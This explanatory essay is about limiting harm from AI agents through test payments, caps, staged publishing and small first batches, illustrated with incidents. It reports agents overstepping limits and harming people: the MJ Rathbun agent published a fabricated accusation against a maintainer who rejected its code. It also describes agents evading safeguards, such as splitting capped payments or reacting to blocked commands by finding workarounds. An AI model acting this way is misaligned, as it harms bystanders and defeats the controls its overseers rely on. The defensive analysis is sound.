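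An agent could make the trader's mistake thousands of times. If it looks up "the address I tested earlier" in a transaction history, it is reading a list that strangers can add to. A prompt telling it to check addresses carefully is weak protection. The full payment should use the same stored record as the test, and a program should compare every character. Partial matching is not enough. Bitquery's first count, published in August, missed the $50 million theft because its program looked for fakes with at least four matching characters at each end, and the fake address in that theft matched only three at the start.

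MetaMask's *Address poisoning scams* describes a wallet warning that blocks a payment to an address closely resembling an earlier one. A program that compares the new address with all earlier payees can recognise a lookalike that arrived months ago. Bitquery argues that a warning at the moment of payment catches only about one theft in six, apparently because only 16% of thefts happen within an hour of the fake's arrival, but such a comparison doesn't depend on how recently the fake arrived. Bitquery's advice to hide the fake entries is still sensible, because a payer can't copy an address that isn't on the screen.

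The account details for a bank transfer can change between the test and the payment. Suppose a customer confirms a micro-entry, a small test deposit, on Monday. On Tuesday, someone who has stolen her password replaces the account number on the retailer's website, and on Wednesday the agent pays the refund to the thief. When companies collect payments online, Nacha requires them to check again if a customer switches to an account number not used before. The retailer should apply the same rule to refunds.

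### Fifty-two million tokens

The trader sent the right amount to the wrong address. On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde made the opposite mistake. It ran on OpenClaw, the software behind Boyd's messages and Yue's deleted emails, and had its own cryptocurrency wallet and account on the social network X. A stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send him roughly that much in a token called LOBSTAR, but sent all the LOBSTAR it held, about 52.4 million tokens.

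SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at about $441,000. The recipient sold them within fifteen minutes for about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether you count the tokens' market price or what the agent could have sold them for.

#### A lost balance or a wrong unit?

The agent's creator, Nik Pash, blamed a restart. Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he described the following sequence:

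1. Strangers had created the LOBSTAR token and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent had seen this balance but had never written it to a file.
2. The session crashed because the name of a tool exceeded a limit of 200 characters. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but a crash skips that step.
3. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it picked up its habit of buying tokens and giving them to people who begged for money. It did not pick up the fact that it already owned about 52 million tokens.
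4. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it.

Yue said her agent lost an instruction when software summarised its conversation. Lobstar Wilde lost a fact because the summary never happened.

Other people suspected a unit error. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, an X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and had misread a number from the software it used. ChainCatcher, another news site, gave the amount sent as 52,439,283 tokens, about a thousand times as many.

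The matching digits are weak evidence for the unit explanation, because anyone could get 52,439 by dividing the amount sent by a thousand. At SolanaFloor's valuation, 52,439 tokens were worth about $441, well above the $320 the stranger had asked for. The unit explanation would also require the wrong amount to have equaled the wallet's entire balance by coincidence. Pash's explanation accounts for the whole balance being sent, and he had access to the agent's records. His explanation is the more likely of the two, although it rests on his word.

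*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, says the agent misinterpreted the request. Neither explanation supports this. The agent seems to have understood that the man wanted about $320.

#### What a penny payment would have caught

A penny payment would probably have caught a unit error. If the agent had first tried to send 10 tokens, worth about 8 cents, the recipient would have received 10,000, worth about $84. Anyone who compared the two amounts would have seen the error. The test has to go through the same calculation as the real payment, though. If a developer types "10" directly into the transfer command, the test skips the calculation that contains the error.

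A penny payment would not have caught the lost balance. The 10 tokens would have arrived correctly, and the agent would then have bought $300 worth, read its balance and sent all 52 million. It had already made several successful gifts of a few hundred dollars, which were much better tests than a penny.

Three checks could have caught the mistake without a payment. The difference between the balances before and after the purchase would have given the right number, as would the amount on the purchase receipt. A program could also have compared the value of the gift with the request and found it more than a thousand times too large.

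An ordinary penny payment won't expose the retailer's missing currencies, which are a unit fault. If the agent sends everyone 17 cents, the amount doesn't come from the refund record, so the missing currency has no effect. Having the agent pay one hundredth of each refund could expose the fault. A customer owed 3,000 yen should then receive 30 yen, about 20 cents, but an agent that assumed dollars would try to send $30. A program that blocks any test payment worth $1 or more would stop that payment but allow the 25 cents due to a customer owed $25.

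This scaled test is most useful when the conversion happens inside a payment company's system, where the retailer can't see it. If the retailer's own agent does the conversion, the retailer can find the same fault by comparing the queue with the customer records, without sending a payment.

### Which test finds which fault?

"Wrong reason" in this table means that the intended person receives the intended amount, but the retailer doesn't owe it. For example, Pash thought the stranger's story about his uncle was made up, so even a correctly calculated $320 might have been a mistake.

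| Fault | Prenote | Micro-entry that the customer confirms | Name check | What else catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account: closed or non-existent | Yes | Yes | Usually, as "no match" or "not possible" | A search for badly formed numbers |
| Wrong owner: a stranger's open account | No | Usually, because the customer can't report the amounts | Usually, unless the names are alike | Asking the customer through a known phone number or address |
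| Wrong amount | No | No | No | Comparison with the order |
| Wrong unit | No | Only if the test amount goes through the same conversion | No | Comparison of totals in each currency |
| Duplicate payment | No | Rarely | No | A unique label for each refund and a search of past payments |
| Wrong reason | No | No | No | A check of the claim itself |

The bank tests cover the first two rows well but contribute little to the others, because their purpose is to check accounts. This becomes a problem when a manager hears that "the test payments went through" and takes this as approval for the whole job.

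Duplicate payments are especially hard to catch with a small test. A retailer's agent might send one penny correctly and then pay a refund twice because the connection dropped before the bank's answer arrived. The penny test would reveal this only if the connection also dropped during the test. The retailer can force the interruption in a sandbox and see whether the agent checks for an earlier payment before trying again.

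Combining tests helps only if they all apply to the same payment. The retailer might confirm an account on Monday, check the name on Tuesday and compare the amount on Wednesday, while the agent edits the record between checks. Any edit should cancel the results that depend on what changed, as with the approval of a held batch.

### Limits the agent cannot change

Some faults will get past every test, so the retailer also needs limits on how much a single mistake can cost. These should be enforced by the bank or by a payment program for which the agent has no password. A spending limit kept in the agent's instructions or memory can be lost in a restart, as Lobstar Wilde's record of its balance was.

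#### Caps per payment and per day

Companies that pay through ACH already have limits on their payments. According to EPCOR, the sender's bank must set and enforce an exposure limit for each company, and monthly, daily and per-transaction limits are common. These limits protect the bank in case the company can't cover its payments. A large retailer's limit may be far more than it would want an agent to spend, so it should ask for a lower one on the account the agent uses.

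If no customer is owed more than $400, the retailer can cap each refund at $400. The cap blocks any 3,000-yen refund that the agent tries to pay as $3,000, but not a 300-yen refund, worth about $2, that it pays as $300. It also doesn't catch refunds that are too small.

A daily cap limits the total paid out. The first 400 refunds should come to about $10,000, but if one customer in fifty had the faulty record, eight of those refunds would be $3,000 each and the total would be nearly $34,000. If the retailer had no cap per payment but set a daily cap of $12,000, the first two wrong refunds would go out and the third would exceed the cap. The retailer would lose $6,000 instead of $24,000.

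The cap needs a fixed currency. A cap of 620,000 in whatever unit Bithumb's employee chose would have let the whole mistaken payout through. For the same reason, the program that enforces the cap should get its exchange rate from an independent source, not the agent.

An agent can also get around a cap by splitting a payment, even if it isn't trying to cheat. If a $3,000 refund fails because of a $400 limit, an agent that wants to complete the task may see eight smaller payments as a practical solution. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reacted to blocked commands in much the same way. The retailer should add a limit of one refund per customer and have the program stop the job after a few rejections.

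Caps also delay legitimate payments. At $50,000 a day, the retailer would need twenty days to pay $1 million. It could raise the cap as earlier payments prove correct, but a person should do that, and only after the time for returns and complaints has passed.

#### Fixed payee records

The agent doesn't need to handle account numbers. It can ask to pay "customer 1047", and the payment program can look up the account in a record that the agent can't edit. This would stop the agent from copying a lookalike address or mistyping a digit. It also makes a successful penny payment better evidence about the later payment, which will go to the same account unless someone changes the record.

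Changes to the customer's recorded account details are then the weak point. The retailer could require a second employee to approve each change, repeat the account test and hold payments to the new account for a few days. It should also notify the customer at the old email address, because a thief who has taken over the customer's website profile may not control that mailbox.

A fixed record of the recipient's address would have helped the trader more than a cap on payment size. The trader meant to send $50 million, so any cap would have had to allow the payment or force the trader to split it. If the trader had sent ten equal payments, waiting for the recipient to confirm each one before sending the next, the loss would have been about $5 million. A payment program that accepted only the recorded address would have refused the transfer.

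#### A small separate balance

The retailer can also give the agent an account that holds only the money for the next batch. With $10,000 in it, the first 400 refunds can't cost more than $10,000, even if someone has set the caps wrongly. This works only if the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically. Since ACH payments don't settle at once, the bank may in effect lend the retailer the money. The retailer should therefore ask the bank to release payments only against funds already in the account.

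Pash had similarly given the agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000, which should have been the most it could lose. But strangers added tokens worth several hundred thousand dollars, and the agent could spend those too. An agent's spending account should therefore accept money only from its owner. If outsiders can pay into it, as they can with most cryptocurrency wallets, a separate program should regularly move anything above the limit to an account the agent can't use.

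## How can a publication be staged when copies cannot be recalled?

A spending limit caps what an agent can lose in payments. Publishing has no equivalent cap, because any reader can copy the text and pass it on. An operator that shows a page to only 1% of visitors can choose its first readers, but can't control who else reads the text later that day.

The risk that a small release spreads depends on how much people want to share the text. If readers decide independently, the formula for random proofs also gives the chance that at least one of them reposts it. Suppose a website shows a new page to 1,000 of its 100,000 daily visitors. If one reader in 500 would repost the page, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 1,000 does. For a dull notice that only one reader in 100,000 would repost, the chance is about 1%. A small release therefore works for routine text but is nearly useless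 for a secret or an accusation.

### What can be shown gradually

Gradual release works for faults in how something runs for the person who opens it. If a redesigned page crashes on old phones, the operator can restore the old page, as in any canary release of software. Apple lets developers spread an app update over seven days, starting with 1% of users who have automatic updates, and pause it if something goes wrong. People who already have the faulty version need a repaired one, but the fault's effects are mostly limited to their phones.

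When the fault lies in what the text tells people, the first reader may be one too many.

| Publication | Can the publisher show it gradually? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Web page layout | Yes | The old page can return, and a broken button harms only those who saw it |
| App update | Yes, if it contains nothing secret | A later version replaces the faulty one |
| Software package in a public registry | Not by the publisher, though users can wait before installing | The registry offers a new version to everyone at once |
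| Regulatory filing | No | Investors are meant to get it at the same time, and it has legal effect |
| News release or economic forecast | No | One journalist can pass on the contents in minutes |
| Statement about a person | No | A single reader, such as an employer, may be enough to do the harm |

For the last four, the publisher has to find the faults before release.

### How npm holds a release for a person

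Developers' software often downloads packages from npm, the JavaScript registry, automatically, so a bad release can run on thousands of computers before anyone reads it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* announced in May 2026 that staged publishing was generally available. It works as follows:

1. A developer, an automated workflow or an agent uploads the finished package to a queue. Nobody can install it from there.
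2. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the package, looks at its name, version and checksum (a fingerprint of the file). The maintainer can also download the exact file and inspect it.
3. The maintainer approves or rejects the package. Both choices require two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.
4. If the maintainer approves, the registry releases that version to everyone.

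npm requires no second factor for the upload, so automated workflows can run unattended. The short-lived credentials that npm issues to those workflows can't approve anything. An agent that holds only such a credential can add packages to the queue but can't release them.

That protection works only if the agent can't get the second factor. npm's approval command accepts the code as typed text, so an agent that can read the maintainer's codes could approve its own package. The codes should come from a device the agent can't use.

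A maintainer can still publish directly while other versions wait in the queue, and so can an automated workflow if its permissions allow it. npm warns that staged publishing alone doesn't make an account more secure. It advises maintainers to delete credentials that bypass two-factor authentication, stop tokens from publishing, and limit automated workflows to staging. Once a workflow is limited to staging, the registry rejects its attempts to publish directly.

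Staging a brand-new package on npm creates a public placeholder under the package's name, although the contents stay hidden. If the name identifies an unannounced product, staging discloses it before release.

#### Approving a hundred at once

npm is introducing batch approval on its website, which lets a maintainer approve up to 100 package versions with one confirmation and one authentication. Each version then succeeds or fails separately, and npm doesn't roll back the successful ones if others fail.

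Suppose an agent prepares new versions of 60 packages that rely on one another. The maintainer approves them all, 59 go live, and the one that fails is a component that 20 of the others need. Anyone who installs one of those 20 may now get an error. The maintainer should approve the shared components first, confirm that they are live, and only then release the packages that use them.

A version marked "waiting" after an interrupted batch may not have started, or npm may have been unable to confirm the result. npm advises refreshing the page and checking before starting another batch. An agent that reports on the release should do the same and not treat "approved" as "published".

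### Will anyone inspect the package?

Security researcher Adnan Khan, quoted in InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available*, urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn on the feature the same day. One developer called it a band-aid that would harm security in the long run. Another replied that it prevents the whole class of attacks in which an intruder takes over the automated release workflow. The reply is convincing about those attacks, because an intruder who controls only the workflow cannot get a release past the queue.

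Getting maintainers to use staging is a harder problem, and some commenters asked why npm doesn't enforce it by default. GitHub plans to make it the default, but only for tokens that currently bypass two-factor authentication. Until then, careless maintainers are probably the least likely to turn it on.

A commenter on Hacker News predicted that people would automate the approval to avoid pressing a button. Others may start approving releases without reading them, as reviewers of any long queue can. The second factor shows that a person was present, but not that they inspected the package.

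*Staged publishing for supply-chain security* (Best, 2026) describes a way to verify a staged package before approving its release. François Best maintains nuqs, a package with more than three million downloads a week. Before approving a release, he rebuilds the package from its source code on his own machine and compares the fingerprint of the result with that of the staged file. If they match, nobody altered the package while GitHub's servers were building it. The comparison takes one command and remains equally thorough however many releases he has approved.

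Matching fingerprints don't show that the source code is good, though. If an agent wrote a fault into the source, both copies will contain it and the fingerprints will match. Someone still has to review the change itself, preferably before the agent builds the package.

Best also found that staged packages don't expire; one of his had been waiting for a month. Like an email draft, a staged package stays unpublished if nobody approves it. He drafts the release notes at the same time but doesn't publish them or create the permanent version label until the package has passed, so he has no public announcement to retract if he rejects it.

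#### Readers who wait

Users of a package can make its release gradual, even if the publisher didn't, by waiting to install new versions. According to the same Hacker News thread, version 11 of pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, by default doesn't download versions less than a day old. LWN reports an estimate that such waiting periods cut exposure to malicious packages by 80–90%.

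The developer Woodruff argues, as reported by LWN, that problems will still be found if all users wait before adopting a new release, because security companies and registry staff have their own reasons to examine it immediately. A Hacker News commenter said almost a dozen companies scan npm in real time. Their software provides the early warning without running anything on a customer's machine. Best notes that a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes.

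Nothing similar protects against a bad news release, because journalists compete to read it first.

### Test registries, test filings and embargoes

Python has a separate test registry, TestPyPI, where developers can upload a package to check how its page looks and whether it installs. This catches a broken description or a missing file. But anyone can browse TestPyPI, so a password left in the package is as exposed there as on the real registry. A test install can also fail because TestPyPI lacks other packages the software needs.

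A package can be removed from a real registry only within limits. npm lets a maintainer withdraw a version during the first 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. These rules followed an incident in March 2016, when a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package that many large projects used indirectly. Software builds failed around the world, and npm restored the package the same day. Withdrawing a publication can therefore itself cause harm, and it doesn't remove the copies people have already installed.

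#### Filing with the US securities regulator

Companies send legally required reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through the EDGAR system. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2025) includes a checklist in which the filer transmits a test filing, reads the response, transmits the live filing and reads the response again. EDGAR checks the test filing's documents and security codes and calculates the fee, but it doesn't charge the fee or release the filing to the public. The test filing has no official status.

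After a live filing, other companies can receive the contents within seconds. The SEC's *EDGAR PDS New Subscriber Document* says that acceptance and distribution together typically take less than two minutes. But the SEC's *Correct, Withdraw, or Delete a Filing* says that staff consider deletion only "in very rare and unusual circumstances", and that some corrections to a filing's form type or file number take several weeks.

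A test filing mostly catches errors of form. If an agent reports revenue of $3 billion instead of $3 million, in the right field and format, EDGAR has no basis for rejecting the filing. The company has to compare the figures with its accounts before it transmits anything.

An agent can also submit a live filing as a test by mistake. Filers who build their own files can include a "test" or "live" tag, and they then choose a test or live link on the website. If the file has a test tag, the SEC treats it as a test even when the filer uses the live link. This prevents accidental publication, but an agent that leaves the tag in could make a company miss a legal deadline. The filing number that appears after transmission doesn't confirm acceptance, because EDGAR issues it before making that decision. The agent should wait for the acceptance message and check that the filing was live.

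When someone fills in a form directly on the EDGAR OnlineForms website, which handles reports of share ownership, the filing is always live. An agent that has learned from the main EDGAR site to submit a test first could publish a real report while trying to submit a test.

#### Copies under embargo

The publisher sends an embargoed copy to chosen readers, often journalists, who agree not to publish anything from it before a set time. They can read the finished text and ask questions while the publisher can still change it. They may notice that a total doesn't add up or that a sentence is unfair to someone, faults that neither TestPyPI nor EDGAR would detect.

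With an embargo, unlike a 1% release to the public, the publisher knows who has the text. If a reader finds an error, the publisher can send everyone on the list a correction before the release time. But an embargo relies on promises, and a single breach can end it for everybody, so it suits a complicated report better than a trade secret. For a simple notice, such as the retailer's refund announcement, the staff who will answer customers' calls make better early readers than the press, because they know what customers will misunderstand and need to read it anyway.

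An agent shouldn't be able to send embargoed copies on its own authority. A person has to decide whom to trust, and the agent should send copies only to recipients on an approved list.

### A staged file that anyone could fetch

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast of November 2025 was staged in a draft area that everyone involved believed was closed to the public. The web developer put it there to go live when the finance minister finished speaking. The OBR's *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025) reported within a week, and its timeline, which the NCSC reproduced, shows how the staging failed.

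The OBR's website ran on WordPress, which hides scheduled pages from anyone who isn't logged in. But the OBR handled its documents with an add-on called Download Monitor, and a setting in it that let visitors open PDFs in their browser also gave each file a public address that bypassed the login. The Stack quotes the investigation's technical adviser, Ciaran Martin, as concluding that this made WordPress's protection redundant. The address was also easy to guess because it followed the same pattern as those of earlier forecasts.

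Somebody had been guessing the file's address, and the NCSC found 534 failed requests, starting at 15:22 the day before. Of these, 520 carried the same unusual browser identification and came from four internet addresses at one provider. For long stretches they arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, and the NCSC considers it highly likely that a program made them. The developer began uploading documents at about 11:30, and one of the four addresses had the full forecast by 11:35:17, so the secret address protected the file for about five minutes at most.

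Attempts to withdraw the file were slow and only partly successful. The OBR learned of the leak from a journalist at 11:43. Ten minutes later its staff tried to remove the file but struggled because the site was overloaded with visitors. Password protection came on at 12:00:54 but doesn't seem to have stopped the downloads. The developer renamed the file at 12:07, the same minute a copy appeared on the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages. The delivery service's storage servers kept supplying copies until 16:16 because the OBR's own controls didn't clear all of them.

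The OBR's investigators initially counted 43 downloads without the delivery service's records, which the website's host had to supply. The later count was hundreds of times larger. A publisher that doesn't control the delivery service may therefore not know how many copies are in circulation when it decides how to respond.

Earlier releases that appeared to go well were not evidence that the hold worked. The same flaw had exposed the March 2025 forecast, and the NCSC found 16 successful requests for it before the end of that speech. Nobody seems to have reported the exposure at the time. The logs for earlier forecasts no longer exist.

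The flaw would have been easy to find with a harmless file. The retailer, for example, can proceed like this with its refund notice and any document attached to it:

1. Upload a placeholder containing the word "test" to the draft area, with the same kind of name as the real document.
2. Request the page and the file from a computer outside the company that isn't logged in. Both requests should fail.
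3. Upload the real document only after that, as late as is practical.
4. Watch for successful requests until the release time, and for repeated failed ones, which show that someone is trying.

An agent needs this test more than a web developer does, because its publishing tool may show "saved as draft" for a page whose attachment is already public. The NCSC warns that anyone whose site relies on such add-ons has to repeat the test before every publication, because an update can change how the add-ons behave.

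The NCSC preferred to move sensitive publications to GOV.UK, the British government's main website, which has scheduled release built in. It also considered keeping the document on an internal system and copying it to the public site only at the release time. This would keep the file out of reach until then, but it would require new software, and the OBR has no dedicated IT team to maintain it. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (June 2026) described interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site.

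### A post about a named person

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and, according to Shambaugh, contained obvious fabrications.

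The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software also involved in the incidents with Boyd, Yue and Lobstar Wilde. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's anonymous operator later described giving it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. This protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh, since the agent could publish on the open web. AI Weirdness argues more generally that an agent able to post to other people's sites is no longer in a sandbox.

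The operator had told the agent to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work there instead of getting messages. When the agent did report comments on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

Of the arrangements above, only an approval queue could have put the post in front of a person before publication, and it would have worked only if that person wanted to stop the post. Releasing it to a few readers first would not have helped, because the harm lay in what it claimed about one man. A preview site would have shown only that the page displayed correctly.

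Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh also found that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of regular activity, day and night, which fits the first explanation. These estimates come from one well-informed victim and are based on public activity and an anonymous statement.

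If the first explanation is right, a queue would have held the attack until the operator acted. But an operator who didn't want to be asked might have approved it without reading it, or never set up the queue. If the operator wanted the attack, a queue that the operator controlled would not have stopped it. A company can require a second employee's approval, but an individual running an agent at home usually has no one in that role.

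A narrower rule would have been more likely to work with this operator. A program outside the agent could let routine posts about code go up and hold any draft that names a person or a user account. The operator would then have had only a few drafts to read. This check would miss a post about "the maintainer who rejected my code", so the program should also hold drafts that link to someone's profile or to a discussion with them.

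The operator wanted a record of the agent's work, and an even simpler change would have been to keep that record on a private page. Instructions alone were not enough. The file that defined the agent's personality contained instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information, but also instructions not to back down and to "call things out".

Journalists often ask the subject of a critical article to respond before publication, which can help catch factual errors. An agent shouldn't do this unsupervised. If the agent had sent Shambaugh the draft while still trying to get its code accepted, the message would have looked like blackmail.

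### How far does a correction travel?

A correction reaches people who return to the original page or happen to see the correction itself, but it doesn't change copies already made. The OBR restored its forecast at 16:28 with a correction slip at the front, but by then there had been more than 22,000 full downloads, all without the slip.

Science offers the best conditions for corrections, because journals label retracted papers and databases record the retraction. Even so, most citations of retracted papers don't mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some citing authors may have finished writing before the paper was retracted, so carelessness may not explain every omission, but their readers were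 still not told.

Shambaugh spent hours on his own account the same day, published it quickly, and believes that it worked "for now". He was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents operate. Even so, his impression, which is not based on a systematic count, is that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This pattern suggests that a rebuttal helps when readers see it alongside the accusation. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online, so anyone who followed a link to the attack could miss the apology.

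The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written. The site admitted that an AI tool had made them up. It took the article down and published a brief statement. A vague retraction can itself mislead readers. Some took the removal to mean that the story of the agent's attack was false, so Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state the specific reason for the retraction.

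A useful correction stays at the original address, identifies the wrong statement and gives the right one. If the original text is harmful, such as an attack on a person or a customer's bank details, the publisher should remove it and leave a notice that explains the removal without repeating the content. The publisher should also ask search engines, web archives and any sites known to have copied the text to remove their copies. For a faulty software package, the maintainer can release a repaired version and attach a warning to the old one, which people will see when they next install it.

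The retailer is less likely to need a correction if its public notice contains very little. The notice should cover who is owed a refund, why, and how to check whether an email about it is genuine. It doesn't need the total, individual sums or an exact payment date. The missing currencies can't make such a notice wrong, so staff can approve and publish it before the first customer gets an email. If each email also directs customers to that page, the retailer can post any dated correction in one place that the people affected already know about.

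## How many people should be in the first real batch, and who?

With the public notice up, the retailer's next step is to send real refunds and emails to customers. Customers in the first batch will encounter any faults the earlier tests missed. A larger batch makes faults easier to notice but exposes more people to them.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Four numbers determine how many people a fault harms on average:

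- N, the number of recipients
- f, the share of them that the fault affects
- n, the size of the first batch
- d, the chance that the sender notices the fault in the first batch and stops

The fault harms fn people in the first batch. If the sender misses it, which happens with chance 1 − d, it also harms f(N − n) of the others. The expected harm is therefore

f[n + (1 − d)(N − n)]

The retailer has 40,000 recipients, and the missing currency affects 2% of them.

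| Plan | Harmed in the first batch | Harmed later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to everyone at once | – | – | 800 |
| 400 first, d = 0.9 | 8 | 79 | 87 |
| 400 first, d = 0.5 | 8 | 396 | 404 |

The totals are averages of two outcomes. About 8 customers suffer if the retailer notices the fault, and about 800 suffer if it doesn't.

The risk to each customer can look negligible even when a batch harms several people. If a customer has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the first batch and a 1 in 50 chance of having the faulty record, their overall risk is 1 in 5,000, but the batch still harms eight people. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) makes the same point about drug trials. Recruiting a second volunteer and drawing lots over who gets the drug and who gets a placebo (a dummy treatment) halves each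 volunteer's risk, but the expected number of injuries stays the same. The Society therefore recommends judging a trial by the expected number of serious harms and leaving each volunteer to weigh their own risk.

### When does a larger batch pay?

The chance of noticing a fault usually rises with the size of the batch, so it can be written as d(n). Differentiating the expected harm with respect to n gives f[d(n) − d′(n)(N − n)]. A larger batch reduces harm only while

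d′(n)(N − n) > d(n)

Suppose the retailer moves one customer from the main run into the first batch. In the main run, she would have escaped the fault with probability d(n), the chance that the retailer notices it in time. She loses that protection in the first batch, and this loss is the term on the right. Her presence also raises the chance of noticing by d′(n), which benefits all N − n people still waiting.

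With 400 customers in the batch and d at 0.9, the next customer is worth adding if they raise the chance of noticing a problem by at least about 1 in 44,000. A hundred more customers would need to raise it by just under a quarter of a percentage point. These thresholds are low because 39,600 people are still waiting. If the whole job had only 1,000 recipients, the same hundred would need to raise the chance by about 15 percentage points.

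The next table uses invented values of d to show how the balance changes.

| First batch | Assumed d | Harmed in the first batch | Harmed later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 2 | 319 | 321 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 8 | 79 | 87 |
| 800 | 0.95 | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| 1,600 | 0.96 | 32 | 31 | 63 |
| 4,000 | 0.97 | 80 | 22 | 102 |

In this example, 800 is the best of the five sizes. Adding more customers helps little because people rarely report the faults that remain, such as a refund that is 17 cents short.

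How quickly d rises depends on how varied the job is. Google advises that a canary needs less traffic when the requests to a service are more alike, and that engineers learn little from a handful of requests to a service with many different uses. Refund emails from one template are very alike. If an agent wrote each email from scratch, the retailer would need a larger batch to learn as much.

### What does the wait cost everyone else?

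While the retailer studies the first batch, 39,600 customers wait for their money, whether or not there is a fault. At 5% interest a year, delaying a $25 refund by one day costs a customer about a third of a cent, or $136 in total. If the job has a 1 in 10 chance of a fault like the missing currency, and d is 0.9, the pause prevents about 71 wrong refunds on average. The pause is worthwhile if each wrong refund does more than about $1.90 of harm.

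Interest understates the harm to a customer who needs the $25 this week, but the pause still seems worthwhile. The decision would be much harder if the emails warned customers that a heater they had bought could catch fire, because they would keep using it until the warning arrived. An hour might then be the longest pause the retailer could justify.

A second pause can help. Suppose the retailer sends to 400 customers, then to 4,000, then to the remaining 35,600, and has a 0.9 chance of noticing the fault at each check. Expected harm falls from 87 to about 23. But this assumes that the second check is just as likely to catch a fault the first one missed. If the same person looks at the same report both times, the second check may add very little.

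### Setting a budget for harm

The retailer could also decide how much harm it is willing to risk and choose the batch size from that. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm of this kind for releasing software features:

1. The company sets a budget for the total loss and a small probability of exceeding it that it will tolerate.
2. It divides that probability among the stages. A 5% tolerance spread evenly over three stages allows about 1.7% at each.
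3. After each stage, the algorithm compares users who have the new feature with users who don't, and estimates how much of the budget is left.
4. It then picks the largest next group that keeps the risk of overspending within the tolerance. If no group is small enough, the release stops.

Suppose the retailer will accept up to ten wrong refunds and fears a fault that affects 2% of customers. A batch of 500 would produce ten wrong refunds on average, but more than ten about four times in ten. To keep that chance near 5%, the retailer would have to limit the batch to about 300 customers.

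The full algorithm suits software better than refunds. Li and colleagues define the loss as the combined effect on everyone who has the feature, so gains for some users can offset losses for others. Paying 392 customers correctly doesn't help the eight who received the wrong sum, so the retailer should count only the harms. The algorithm also requires the company to measure the loss at each stage, but someone who saw another customer's bank details may never report it.

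### What only real recipients can show

A first batch of 400 would harm eight people even if the retailer were certain to notice the currency fault. It would harm them needlessly, because a check of the queue would have found the fault first. The batch should be used only to find faults that harmless checks can't reveal, such as real customers mistaking the email for a scam and asking their banks to reject the payment.

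The Royal Statistical Society says drug researchers are morally obliged, before a human trial, to reduce their uncertainty about a drug as far as they can without using people. It concedes that some uncertainty will always remain, since the purpose of the trial is to reduce it.

### Six men in seventy minutes

Drug researchers choose a first batch whenever they give a new drug to people, and the best-known failure shows that a group of six can be too large. On 13 March 2006, a research company in London began the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men afterwards, describe what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

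The infusions began at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart. Severe headaches set in 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so by the time the first man was likely to feel ill, the others had the drug too. Their immune systems released a flood of inflammatory signals, called a cytokine storm. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill. They all survived, but *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025) reports that two years later all six had memory difficulties and one had needed parts of his fingers amputated.

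The researchers did plan the trial in stages, treating four groups of eight at rising doses and observing each group for 14 days before starting the next. But according to the volunteers' information sheet, the infusions within a group would be staggered "for practical reasons", and the interval between infusions was too short to protect anyone. The Royal Statistical Society reported that the ethics committee did not question this interval.

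In the formula, f was 100%. Dosing one man would have revealed the fault, so dosing each further man added harm and almost no information. Waiting a day after the first infusion would have spared the other five.

Earlier tests had given false reassurance, much as a sandbox can. Monkeys had shown no signs of illness at 500 times the men's dose per kilogram. *Use of flow cytometry for investigating immunomodulatory effects of medicines*, by Stebbings, Eastwood and colleagues, later reported laboratory procedures that would have predicted the reaction. Such a test is easier to design once you know what to look for, but the result suggests that even the first man need not have been harmed.

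### One person first

The British government's expert group recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, also wanted a smaller test dose given first. The retailer can copy both precautions by starting with one customer whose refund is small.

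Researchers call the first person a sentinel. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, in its 2017 version, describes the procedure:

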